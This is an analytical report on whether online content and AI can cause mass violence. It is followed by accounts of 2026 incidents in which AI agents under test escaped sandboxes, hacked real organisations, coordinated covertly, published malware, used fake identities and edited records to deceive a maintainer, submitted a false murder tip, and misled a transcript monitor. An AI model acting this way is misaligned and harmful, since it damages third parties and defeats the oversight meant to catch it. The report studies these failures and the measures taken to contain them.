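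Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, used Rwanda's hills to estimate how much of the violence the station caused. An FM signal needs a fairly clear path from the transmitter, so a hill can block reception in one village but not the next. The station's founders may have put their two transmitters where they expected the most support, which would bias a simple comparison of villages with and without reception. Yanagizawa-Drott therefore compared villages within the same commune, a local district, and adjusted for each village's distance from the transmitter, altitude and terrain. The remaining differences in reception depended mostly on whether a hill happened to be in the way.

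In simplified form, the model was:

*log(people prosecuted) = β × share of the village with reception + village characteristics + commune effect + chance*

The number of people later prosecuted in local courts is a proxy for the number who took part. The commune effect controls for anything neighbouring villages had in common, such as a violent mayor. β measures how participation changed with reception.

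Across 1,065 villages, a one-standard-deviation increase in reception, or about 23 percentage points more of a village's area with a signal, was associated with 12% to 13% more participants. Nationwide, this comes to about 51,000 people, or a tenth of all those prosecuted. Another station that did not call for genocide had no such effect, so radio reception alone does not seem to explain the result.

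About 22,000 of the 51,000 were prosecuted as members of militias or other organised groups, and roughly 16,000 of those took part because of broadcast reception in neighbouring villages rather than their own. This fits perpetrators' accounts that the broadcasts persuaded a few local leaders, who then recruited others in person.

The political scientist Scott Straus had already challenged the popular belief that radio drove the genocide. His paper *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects* reports a survey of 210 convicted perpetrators, chosen at random from 15 prisons. Asked whether radio had led them to take part, 15% of those who answered said yes, but nobody named it as the most important reason. Most said that an official, a local leader or a group of violent men had recruited them face to face, at home, in a bar or at a market.

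Straus also found that the timing of the violence did not fit with radio being the main cause. Most of the killing took place in April, while the most extreme surviving broadcasts date from mid-May onwards. Violence also began early in some areas that the station probably did not reach. But he thinks the broadcasts did some harm. In and around the capital, presenters named people and places that killers then attacked, and perpetrators who said radio had incited them were more likely to have led the violence.

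These findings conflict less with Yanagizawa-Drott's than they seem to. One perpetrator in ten and 15% of survey answers are both small shares, though they measure different things. A man recruited by his neighbour would not blame the radio in a survey, even if the radio had influenced the neighbour.

Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, objects that reception is a poor measure of who listened. People carried radios to hillside fields, where the signal was better, or gathered at the house of someone who had a set. One militia member listened to the radio on the roof of his shop in the mornings, then told people what he had heard. Danning also tested Yanagizawa-Drott's model on villages left out of the calculation and found that adding reception did not improve its predictions of violence.

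This makes the figure of 51,000 less certain, but not necessarily too high. If people in villages with bad reception heard the station anyway, the comparison would tend to understate its effect. And a factor that caused a tenth of the violence might barely improve predictions, because villages differ in so many other ways.

The broadcasts carried the state's authority, which anonymous accounts lack. Listeners could conclude that the government would not punish them for killing Tutsis or taking their property. They also had reason to fear refusing, because militias and soldiers killed thousands of Hutus who opposed the campaign. The state had weapons and men in nearly every district, and the radio added some recruits. But the signal reached only about a fifth of the population. A government spreading the same message by phone today could reach many more people, and Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate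 gives some reason to expect that more would take part.

### Facebook in Germany and VK in Russia

More than a million asylum seekers came to Germany in 2015 and 2016, and some Germans responded with vandalism, arson and assaults. *Fanning the flames of hate* (Müller and Schwarz, 2021) found that when hostility to refugees rose on Facebook, attacks rose more in towns with heavy social media use than in otherwise similar towns with less.

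Online hostility toward refugees and attacks on them could have had the same cause, such as a crime in the news that made people angry. To check, Müller and Schwarz used major outages of Facebook and of local internet connections, which take people offline without changing what they think about refugees. If social media helps to cause the violence, the link between online hostility and attacks should weaken during an outage, and it did.

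A later study supports this. From 2018, Germany's NetzDG law required large platforms to remove illegal hate speech quickly. Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2022), in *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, found that the law reduced attacks on refugees in towns with more far-right Facebook users.

The German government did not want the attacks and prosecuted attackers, so content can apparently increase violence without official support. But the attackers were mostly individuals or small groups in places where hostility to refugees was already common, and neither study suggests that their attacks were turning into organised killing.

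In Russia, social media seems to have had more effect on whether people acted than on what they believed. After a fraudulent parliamentary election in December 2011, protests broke out in many cities. *Social Media and Protest Participation* (Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova, 2020) examines the role of VK, Russia's most popular social network. Its founder, Pavel Durov, first offered it to fellow students at Saint Petersburg State University. Cities that happened to send more students there while he was there adopted VK early and still had more users in 2011. Cities that sent more students a few years earlier or later did not have this advantage, so the researchers could treat the difference as close to random.

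They estimated that 10% more VK users in a city raised the chance of a protest by 4.6 percentage points and the number of protesters by 19%. But cities with more VK users also supported the government more, in elections and in a survey. Protests were less common where users were divided between VK and Facebook, although people discussed the fraud on both. They concluded that VK increased protests mainly by helping people who were already unhappy find one another and agree on where to go.

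Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2023) reported in *Online Corrigendum to “Social Media and Protest Participation”* that the study had used the wrong coordinates for 58 of the 625 cities. With the right ones, the original method could no longer distinguish the effect of VK from chance. They say this is because the method adjusted for the distances to both Moscow and Saint Petersburg, which rise and fall almost exactly together. Using driving distances instead gives about 4.3 points and 18%, close to the first results. But the 95% range for the number of protesters runs from about 1% to 50%, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

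Most of the protesters in Russia were peaceful, so the result is not direct evidence about mass violence. It does suggest that an AI agent's ability to organise a crowd might matter more than its ability to persuade one. Other research suggests that easier communication can also reduce violence. Danning cites studies that linked mobile phone coverage to more collective violence in Africa but fewer attacks on troops in Iraq.

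### What the United Nations found in Myanmar

In August 2017, after militants from the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, attacked police posts in western Myanmar, the army burned hundreds of villages, killed thousands of people and drove more than 700,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh. People often cite this as the clearest case of social media causing mass violence, though the UN Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar's *Report of the detailed findings* (2018) is more cautious about social media's role.

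The investigators called the role of social media "significant" (Euronews, 2018) and described Facebook as "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate" in a country where, for most users, Facebook was the internet. They said the company had been slow to respond. They did not estimate how much violence the posts had caused, and called for an independent and thorough examination of that question. The stronger, often-quoted phrase "determining role" comes from remarks the mission's chair made six months earlier, which Time reported.

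The report mentions Facebook 289 times, but Asia Times found that most of these mentions only cite it as the source of a speech, photograph or statement that a general or official had posted there.

Myanmar's army was also responsible for some of the hate speech against the Rohingya. The Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar's *Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook* (2024) traced the army's role by examining 43 Facebook pages from the second half of 2017. The army ran some of this campaign covertly, so it was an influence operation, and it coincided with mass killing.

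The Facebook posts probably did more to make civilians accept the violence than to cause it. Soldiers did most of the killing, under orders, and an army that had decided to expel a minority did not need Facebook to instruct its troops. Opinio Juris' *‘The Role of Social Media is Significant’* (2018) notes that the UN report describes decades of discrimination before anybody there had a Facebook account. Civilians who believed that the Rohingya were dangerous intruders had less reason to hide them or protest, and some joined in. The size of this effect is unknown because no study has compared parts of Myanmar with and without Facebook the way Yanagizawa-Drott compared villages in Rwanda.

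### Lynchings in India

In Rwanda and Myanmar the state wanted the killing, but nobody seems to have planned the Indian lynchings of 2018, which political scientists have linked to rumours on WhatsApp.

Messages in several languages warned parents that gangs were coming to kidnap their children. One popular video seemed to show two men on a motorcycle snatching a boy from the street. It came from a child-safety film made in Pakistan, and somebody had cut the ending, in which the men bring the boy back. Over the year, crowds in several states killed more than 20 people. On 1 July, a crowd in the village of Rainpada in Maharashtra beat to death five men from a nomadic community who had come to beg.

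The rumour was the motive for these killings. The killers did not know their victims, and no militia had gathered the crowds. Police tried to intervene in some cases but were badly outnumbered. Existing distrust of outsiders and of the police made the rumour more dangerous, but without the rumour these men would very probably have lived.

Crowds have acted on similar stories without phones. In 1994, villagers in Guatemala beat an American tourist almost to death over a rumour that foreigners were stealing children for their organs. WhatsApp let such stories spread faster and further, along with a video that looked like proof. In July 2018 the company limited Indian users to forwarding a message to five chats at once. Officials sent out warnings, and in some districts people with loudspeakers went from village to village to deny the rumours, but a crowd killed one of them.

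Each killing remained a separate event. No crowd went on to the next town, because once the strangers were dead there was no enemy left to pursue, and no leader wanted to continue.

### Riots in England and the fall of Nepal's government

On 29 July 2024, a teenager killed three girls at a dance class in Southport, in north-west England. Within hours, social media accounts and a website posing as a news outlet gave him a false Muslim-sounding name and claimed he was an asylum seeker who had arrived by boat. The following evening, a crowd attacked a mosque in the town. Over the next week, riots spread to more than 20 towns and cities, and rioters tried to burn down hotels housing asylum seekers.

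Police said on the evening of the attack that the suspect was born in Cardiff, and said the next day, before the first riot, that the name was false. A judge allowed newspapers to publish his real name on 1 August, and the worst violence came two or three days later. Many rioters therefore either had not heard the truth or did not care. They were angry about immigration, and people had been protesting outside the same kinds of hotels for years. The false story gave them an occasion to riot and led them to attack the mosque first.

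The girls' murder might have led to riots even without the lie, since the suspect's parents had come from Rwanda. Police inspectors later found no compelling evidence that any one group had planned the riots. People organised through local Facebook groups and Telegram channels, much as protesters in Russia had through VK.

The authorities ended the riots by putting thousands of extra police on the streets and sending rioters to prison within days. No one died in the disorder. Telegram users then circulated a list of dozens of immigration offices and law firms to attack on 7 August. Police prepared for serious violence, but thousands of anti-racism protesters turned up and hardly any rioters did. The list had reached many people, but by then they could see that rioters were quickly being sent to prison.

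AI played a small part. Baele's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* describes fake pictures of tall, muscular Irishmen marching together, which far-right groups shared during riots in Dublin the same summer. The pictures were obviously artificial, but they could still encourage people who liked what they saw. However, Baele calls extremists' use of generative AI to date "sporadic and disjointed".

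Protests brought down Nepal's government in September 2025. Early that month, young Nepalis were sharing photographs of politicians' children with designer clothes and expensive cars. Much of this material was genuine. On 4 September the government blocked 26 social media platforms that had not registered with it, and on the 8th thousands of people marched on parliament. Police opened fire and killed 19 of them. The government lifted the ban that night, but the next day crowds burned parliament, the Supreme Court and politicians' homes, and Prime Minister K. P. Sharma Oli resigned. The unrest killed more than 70 people in all.

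The photographs gave people a vivid example of the corruption they were already angry about, and social media helped them organise. But the government made its own position much worse when it blocked the platforms and police then shot demonstrators. The crowd was protesting on 8 September, but after the shootings many people wanted the government gone.

The Nepalese state came close to breaking down, but the army stayed united and took control of the streets within about a day. Protesters debated who should lead the country on Discord, a chat service, and on 12 September a former chief justice, Sushila Karki, became interim prime minister. Repeating these events through an influence operation would require a government as unpopular as Oli's and police who fired on a crowd at the right moment. An AI system could help create the crowd but could not count on the police firing on it.

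### False reports in markets and military crises

Governments and banks can check a false report much faster than a crowd can, though some of them act before checking. At 1:07 p.m. on 23 April 2013, hackers who had taken over the Associated Press news agency's Twitter account posted that there had been two explosions at the White House and that President Obama was hurt. American share prices fell by about 1% in a few minutes, partly because trading programs read headlines and sell automatically. The agency's staff said the post was false, reporters at the White House could see that nothing had happened, and prices recovered within about ten minutes.

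Paper losses exceeded $130 billion on one index, but they disappeared before they could affect anyone except the people who had traded in those minutes. The crude picture of an explosion near the Pentagon ten years later had a smaller effect. The 2013 post was believable only because it came from a real news agency's account, so the incident depended on hacking as well as communication.

One of the most alarming hoaxes in a military crisis was a telephone call. In November 2008, while gunmen from Pakistan were still attacking Mumbai, a caller posing as India's foreign minister threatened Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, with war. Pakistan put its air force on high alert. The American secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, reached the real minister, who denied making the threat, and the alarm passed within about a day.

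One caller reached Pakistan's head of state and got the nuclear-armed country to change its military posture. Voice cloning would now make the impersonation easier. But Pakistan's response was a defensive alert, which gave its leaders time to check the story; they would have needed to be sure of it before attacking. The greater danger was that India might have noticed the alert and mistaken it for preparation to attack.

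In December 2016 a website called AWD News ran an invented story in which an Israeli defence minister threatened to destroy Pakistan with nuclear weapons if it sent troops to Syria. The story attributed the threat to a man who had left the post seven months earlier. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, answered on Twitter that Israel had forgotten "Pakistan is a Nuclear state too". Israel's defence ministry replied the next day that the quotation was false. No forces are known to have moved. Israel and Pakistan had no active military dispute, and Asif could not order a nuclear launch alone. Still, he threatened another country without checking the story, which he could have done by looking up who Israel's defence minister was.

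On 16 March 2022, three weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, a fake video appeared of President Volodymyr Zelensky telling his soldiers to lay down their arms. Hackers put it on a Ukrainian television channel's website and ran a similar message along the bottom of its broadcast. The fake was poor, with an oversized head and the wrong voice. Zelensky posted a denial from his phone almost immediately, and social media companies removed copies the same day. His government had warned people two weeks earlier to expect such a video. No Ukrainian unit is known to have surrendered because of the video.

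Even if the fake had been more convincing, soldiers get their orders from commanders, not television, and a unit that saw the video could ask its headquarters. The video would be more dangerous if the headquarters had lost its communications, but cutting them would again take a physical attack or hacking.

India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir. Both countries' social media filled with old footage and clips from video games. One deepfake showed a Pakistani army spokesman admitting the loss of two fighter jets. Fact-checkers identified it as fake within about a day, but by then it had hundreds of thousands of views and some Indian news outlets had repeated it. Several Indian television channels also falsely reported that India's navy had attacked the port of Karachi.

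These stories came during the fighting, so they cannot have started it, but they could have made it harder to stop. A public that thinks its side is easily winning may see a ceasefire as a betrayal. But senior officers on both sides spoke over their military hotline on 10 May and, under American pressure, agreed to stop. They had their own reports on which aircraft and ports had survived, and the false stories on television do not seem to have changed their decision.

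When American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, AI-generated pictures of him in custody drew millions of views before most people had seen a real one. Journalists used a Google tool to find a hidden watermark in one of them the same day. Because the capture had really happened, the fake pictures were unlikely to start a new crisis. A few hours without a genuine picture would matter more if the event itself were invented.

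### The checks before a nuclear launch

A forged video of a missile launch would not enter the system that warns an American president of an attack. Satellites detect the heat of rocket engines, and radar stations then track the missiles. The military wants both kinds of sensor to show an attack, because the same fault is unlikely to affect both. Officers judge whether the warning is real, advisers join the president on a call, and the president has to prove their identity with a code before giving an order. The crews who would fire the missiles check the order against their own codes, and no single person can launch a missile.

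These checks have stopped false alarms that were much more convincing than a video. On 9 November 1979, a training program put a simulated Soviet attack on the screens of America's warning centre. Officers checked with satellites and radar stations, which had detected nothing, and called off the alarm within minutes. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system signalled the launch of five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reported it as a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve many more missiles. He was right, but he was guessing, and another officer might have reported an attack.

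In March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile that landed in Pakistan, and even that did not start a war. Pakistan's air defences tracked the missile, and the government protested but did not retaliate. India publicly admitted the mistake two days later. The two countries were not in a crisis at the time, and Pakistan might have reacted differently during their May 2025 conflict.

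If a forgery had to get past four checks that each missed one fake in ten, only one in 10,000 would get through, provided the checks failed independently. In a crisis they may not, because the same fear that makes a president believe a video may also affect the advisers and the officers reading the radar. If a fake happened to arrive at the same time as a faulty sensor reading, each could seem to confirm the other.

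*Three Tweets to Midnight*, a 2020 Hoover Institution collection of studies, is mostly about these indirect effects. It focuses more on how false information could influence leaders, their advisers and the public than on whether a tweet could trigger a launch by itself. In the same year, Heather Williams and Alexi Drew of King's College London suggested that officials should avoid tweeting during a crisis, because a rival may not know whether a post like Asif's reflects policy or anger.

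War games provide some evidence on how people make decisions when they cannot trust their information. Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer ran one with 580 players, who acted as leaders of a country in a crisis with a nuclear-armed rival. The researchers told some teams that hackers might be able to disable their nuclear command network. This did not necessarily make players want to fire first, contrary to many strategists' fears. But some responded by giving lower-ranking officers the authority to launch, or by automating part of the process.

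That response is worrying because it removes people who might have spotted a forgery. But the game tested fear of hacking, not reactions to a fake video or voice. Its players also knew that nobody would die, which could have made them bolder or calmer than real leaders. There seems to be no comparable experiment in which real decision-makers receive a convincing forgery under time pressure.

India and Pakistan probably have less protection against a false report of an attack than the United States and Russia. A missile could cross between them in well under ten minutes, and they have fewer sensors to contradict the report. But neither is known to plan on launching before a missile lands, so a leader could wait to see whether the attack was real. A forgery would be most dangerous between countries with short warning times, no working hotline and a policy of firing first if they expect an attack.

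### Violence without preparation

Propaganda about a minority does not always have the intended effect. Danning cites research finding that the same Nazi radio broadcasts increased denunciations of Jews in parts of Germany with a long history of antisemitism but had the opposite effect where antisemitism had been rare. Someone planning to start a massacre with messages alone would therefore need to know where people were already willing to act, and choosing the wrong place could make the massacre harder to start.

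An AI agent could help with that choice by reading local forums in a hundred districts and concentrating on those where people were already talking about weapons or revenge. It could also make the hatred look more popular than it is. In 2022 the AI developer Yannic Kilcher trained a language model on an extremist discussion board and had it post tens of thousands of messages there. Baele reports that users took a long time to realise what was happening, and meanwhile kept talking and received many more replies that agreed with them. Nobody is known to have become violent as a result, but the incident suggests that an AI could make a small group planning an attack feel like part of a large one.

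Encouragement alone was not enough to cause the largest massacres. In Rwanda and Myanmar, the people who ordered or led the killing controlled armed men and did not fear arrest. Online content is not known to have caused killing on that scale in any country where the authorities were trying to prevent it. In England and Germany, the police hindered the violence, and it remained limited.

The Indian lynchings are the closest example of online content causing lethal violence by itself. Crowds acting on rumours killed more than 20 people in a year without any organiser. Ten times as many lynchings would kill more than 200, which is mass violence by number even though each crowd acted alone. An AI system could write a different rumour for every district, with a local accent and a photograph of a local road. But it is unclear whether more rumours would have led to more killings in 2018. Most villages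 that received the kidnapping videos did not attack anybody, and a second or third video might have made people either more frightened or more sceptical.

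## What AI systems did when they reached the live internet in 2026

People sent the messages that came before the riots and massacres described so far. Paul Christiano and others also fear AI systems that act without anyone asking them to, and in 2026 several organisations reported that AI systems had done this on the live internet. In most cases, models being tested for hacking ability broke into other people's computers to try to pass the tests. None of the disclosed incidents involved an attempt to influence the public.

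### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The best-known incident took place in July, but the problems behind it began in the spring. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in many training runs were meant to work offline and separately from one another. On 12 May one of them left a note for the others on an internal server that supplied software. Two weeks later, an agent used that server to reach the internet.

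One team at OpenAI saw signs of this in late May, but the leaders who later handled the security response did not realise how significant the signs were. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to agents using the server as a message board and decided the test could continue, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports. In early July the agents overloaded the server. OpenAI rebuilt it, incidentally deleting the messages, and resumed testing. By 8 July the agents had a new message board.

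The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which has 898 tasks. In each task, a model has to attack a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. There were 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. The models had no direct internet connection, but they reached the internet by exploiting previously unknown flaws in the software server, then searched other companies' systems for the answers. Most of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

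From 11 July, the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. They gained full control of one server, obtained some private data and login details, and copied some private test data to a public page. OpenAI (2026) also found that the agents had used exposed passwords to enter four accounts on four other services. They then returned to OpenAI's own network and gained administrator access to a group of research computers.

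Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, before OpenAI had connected the intrusion with its own models. OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July, eight days after the agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers and nearly eight weeks after one of them first got online. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

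The agents gained nothing from this. Many had already found the right flag by cheating, but the reasoning they wrote before acting shows that they expected the test to check how they had found it, which OpenAI's version did not do.

Some agents refused to take part, describing the attack as unethical in their reasoning. Another agent noted that an attack on Hugging Face went beyond its task and stopped. When a different agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, the agent that had stopped treated the message as authorisation and went ahead. OpenAI is now training its models to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority to give them.

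### Four break-ins at Anthropic

On 23 July, after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began reviewing its records of 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. It stopped all its hacking tests the same day. By the next day it had found three incidents, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The earliest had happened in April, about three months before Anthropic found it. Anthropic managed to contact two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in.

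In each test, a Claude model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a flag. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests, had left the connection open. The models could therefore reach the internet without breaking out of the test environment.

In the first incident, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four separate runs, taking login details and reaching a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic later added that the model had deleted records. In all four runs, the model eventually identified the system as real in its reasoning but carried on.

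Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious program in a public software library, from which it could have spread further. The program was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company that scans new programs for malicious code. Claude obtained that company's login details and used them to get further into its systems.

The third model, an internal research prototype, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after concluding that the company was real. When Anthropic reran the model from earlier points in the same run, it usually continued the attack. The stop may therefore have been luck, though it first looked like a sign that newer models behave better.

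The first search had missed some test runs that also had internet access. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident among them, which had gone unnoticed since January. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems after failing to find a way to abandon its task. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts from testing and training. An automatic filter picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

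Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it said that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had treated real systems as part of a simulation. In September it said that it should not have relied so heavily on the models' statements about what they believed. It now identified two faults in the models' behaviour. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. The other was recklessness, a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task.

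In experiments, Anthropic restarted a model partway through an incident and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to mention possible harm, but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Fresh copies of the model that saw the same evidence without the earlier steps were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Opus 4.7 responded better and attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

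Mythos 5's biased reasoning also misled a new monitor that Anthropic tested, an AI model that reads transcripts after the event. The monitor missed the incident because that reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated.

### Fake identities in a British test

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), by contrast, had deliberately turned on internet access so that agents could download the tools they needed. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI gave seven models the task of finding protected data in a simulated network and ran the test 122 times. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour, about three days after the first unauthorised actions.

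AISI found 19 such actions in ten runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one run. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several online identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When somebody questioned the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code.

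The agent also sent messages and files directly to real people to persuade them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. AISI said it had never seen a model target real people this way before. It found no resulting real-world harm, but warned that in several cases only an alert human had prevented harm.

In some runs, a mistake in the instructions implied that the task had no legitimate solution. That may have encouraged the agents to look elsewhere, but some behaved this way even when they had everything they needed. OpenAI points out that nobody had told the agents what they could and could not do on the internet. A person hired to test a company's security would normally get such rules in writing, but would know without them that inventing supporters to deceive a stranger was off limits.

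There is much less information about the cases at Meta and Google. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) covers Meta's incident in a single clause, so these cases are weak evidence either way.

### The false murder tip and Anthropic's October disclosure

On 9 October Anthropic published further incidents from its tests and its employees' use of Claude, sorted into four groups. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access code, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on the pages it could fetch.

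Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. The company did not name most of the organisations, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It said the cases found so far had minimal real-world impact and were much less serious than the earlier break-ins.

On 18 July, in a case that involved no hacking, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks for randomly selected webpages and then carry them out. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where Philadelphia police collect information about unsolved killings. Claude filled in the form as though it might know something about one of them, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). *Anthropic's Claude AI fabricates eyewitness account* (Sinkewicz, 2026) describes the tip as an invented eyewitness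 account.

The website's system marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police. The police learned of the tip from Anthropic on 7 October, 81 days after Claude sent it, and then found it in the site's records. In a statement, the department reminded technology companies that such cases involve "real victims, grieving families" and investigators.

Of the disclosed incidents, this one came closest to causing harm through false information. If the tip had reached a detective, it could have wasted days of work or put an innocent person under suspicion. It is a small example of how an AI system can put a false claim in front of an official without first building an audience, since the police had set up a form for strangers to write to them. But the police expect bad tips and check them before acting, and one false statement about one murder is very far from mass violence.

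The task's design was partly to blame. Anthropic had apparently let a model that invents its own tasks submit whatever it wrote, and the obvious thing to do on a page that asks for tips is to send one. In another case, a Claude model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped just before submitting them. Anthropic calls most of the behaviour in its October report "persistence", meaning that when Claude cannot complete a task as given, it "works around a restriction instead of stopping". That describes the link-shortening well but is less convincing for the murder tip, because the accounts mention no restriction that Claude had to get around.

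### Whether any system tried to influence the public

No disclosed incident involved an AI system trying to change public opinion, stir up hatred or affect an election. When the models wrote to anybody outside the test, it was usually to get something that would help them finish a task.

The British test came closest to the methods of an influence operation, because the agent used several fake identities to make it look as though independent people agreed. Schroeder and colleagues fear that swarms will do the same to whole communities. In this test, the agent tried to get a handful of software developers to accept a piece of code.

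OpenAI's agents considered something similar and decided against it. One agent proposed sending a polite email to a dataset's owner to ask for access, but raised an ethical concern and asked the other agents to agree or object. OpenAI quotes a reply that rejected the idea because it would mean manipulating a real person, although the group was already breaking into Hugging Face by then.

These disclosures are better evidence about hacking than about persuasion, because the companies were mostly looking for unexpected internet connections and break-ins, and the tests rewarded finding a flag. The incidents show that a current model can invent people and lie to strangers without anyone asking it to, which AISI believes was largely theoretical until recently. They provide no evidence that a model would do so to gain power or cause violence.

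### Careless security or misaligned behaviour

Yann LeCun blames badly designed sandboxes for the break-ins, and the companies' reports contain plenty of evidence for this. Anthropic and Irregular each failed to check whether a test was offline. OpenAI had not applied its best monitoring to its test and let the test continue after an alert. AISI relied on general security monitoring instead of watching the agents as they worked, and admits it was too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved. Anthropic thinks its four incidents would not have happened if the tests had been offline as intended.

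But poor security cannot explain why models with the same access behaved differently. In the British test, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of 43 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, and the other five models in none of 44. If Mythos 5 and Sol had been equally prone to such behaviour, a gap at least that large would appear by chance only about 2% of the time. The true uncertainty is greater because the runs were not fully independent, as some agents reused accounts that earlier ones had left behind. Still, LeCun's explanation fits this case worst, because the sandbox held throughout the test and the connection was open deliberately.

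Anthropic saw a similar difference when it simulated its own incidents. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. In their reasoning, the models described the environment as simulated, so these rates may not carry over to the real internet. The results suggest that changes in training can reduce the problem without removing it.

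Some of the bad behaviour seems to have come from mistakes in training. "Reward hacking" means getting a high score without doing the task properly, for instance by finding the answer sheet. OpenAI found that a training run that helped to produce its research model had rewarded attempts to search for hidden files and test the limits of the system, and that these attempts had become more common during the run. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a model deliberately trained on 80 sets of tasks that allowed reward hacking. In simulations, this model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other companies' systems, while the version without this training did not behave as badly.

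Better engineering could therefore prevent some misaligned behaviour as well as some escapes. In a spring review, Anthropic flagged problems in more than 10% of the environments it was using to train its models. It fixed those environments before using them again, but acknowledges that it misses some problems. It found no single cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning.

OpenAI found that a model's attempts to compromise other systems during the ExploitGym test could become more than a hundred times less frequent when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT. Because testers usually switch off many of these protections, they have good reason to keep the models offline, and the incidents are a poor guide to how often ordinary customers would see such behaviour.

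In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, Bruce Schneier (2026) calls what happened in the British test "genie behavior". A genie grants a wish in a way the wisher never intended, which fairly describes most of these cases. The models kept pursuing their task by means that no reasonable person would have approved. This is misaligned behaviour, but much milder than the hidden plan to escape human control that Christiano fears.

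Anthropic says that its models never tried to hide their actions in the four incidents it examined, and it found no sign of any goal beyond the assigned task. In the British test, however, an agent using Mythos 5 rewrote its own record after somebody challenged it. It probably did so only to get the code approved, but the motive would have made little difference to the maintainer it was lying to.

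### Taking the models offline

Before OpenAI publicly linked the Hugging Face break-in to its own systems, it had paused access to a model for long tasks that had taken unwanted actions during internal use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described the model on 20 July. By then, the company had restored limited access after adding monitoring and giving users more control.

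OpenAI says that after the break-in it stopped using its most advanced models on research computers for any work that could run code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case what could resume. The two-week pause in reinforcement learning gave staff time to strengthen the research systems, but a model still got online in September, which led to the second pause.

Anthropic halted some of its riskier training for several weeks and resumed its hacking tests under stricter rules. Tests now run without internet access by default, and testers must verify this before each one starts. Anthropic also asks testers to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of telling the model that it has no access. A false statement about the connection had given Claude a reason to treat the real internet as fake.

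*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the October findings led Anthropic to go further and suspend live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The suspension covers evaluations, but some of the disclosed actions took place while employees were using Claude for other work. AISI had already decided that its staff must justify each decision to connect a hacking test to the internet.

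OpenAI's largest change came on 23 October, when it announced that its frontier models would no longer have live internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). The models now use a stored version of the web (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*). With the new controls in place, OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced systems (KSL, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*). OpenAI found gaps in the new arrangement during its own tests and then addressed them.

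### Why this is not necessarily an air gap

A model can be off the internet and still be connected to other computers. In a typical test, the model runs on specialised chips in a data centre and constantly exchanges text with a sandbox on another machine, where the commands it produces are run. Anthropic's rules for outside testers allow the sandbox only one external connection, to the service that passes text to the model and returns its replies.

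A developer could put the chips, the sandbox, the stored web pages and the monitoring equipment on one isolated network and have staff work inside it. Only new data and finished results would need to cross the air gap. The gap could not go between the model and its sandbox, because an agent may issue thousands of commands in a single run and a person would have to carry each one across.

The offline web copy makes an air gap more practical because it removes the main reason for a live connection. But if a cable still connects the training computers to the rest of the company, there is no air gap, and isolation depends on software. Software isolation failed at OpenAI in July because of unknown flaws and in September because of wrong settings.

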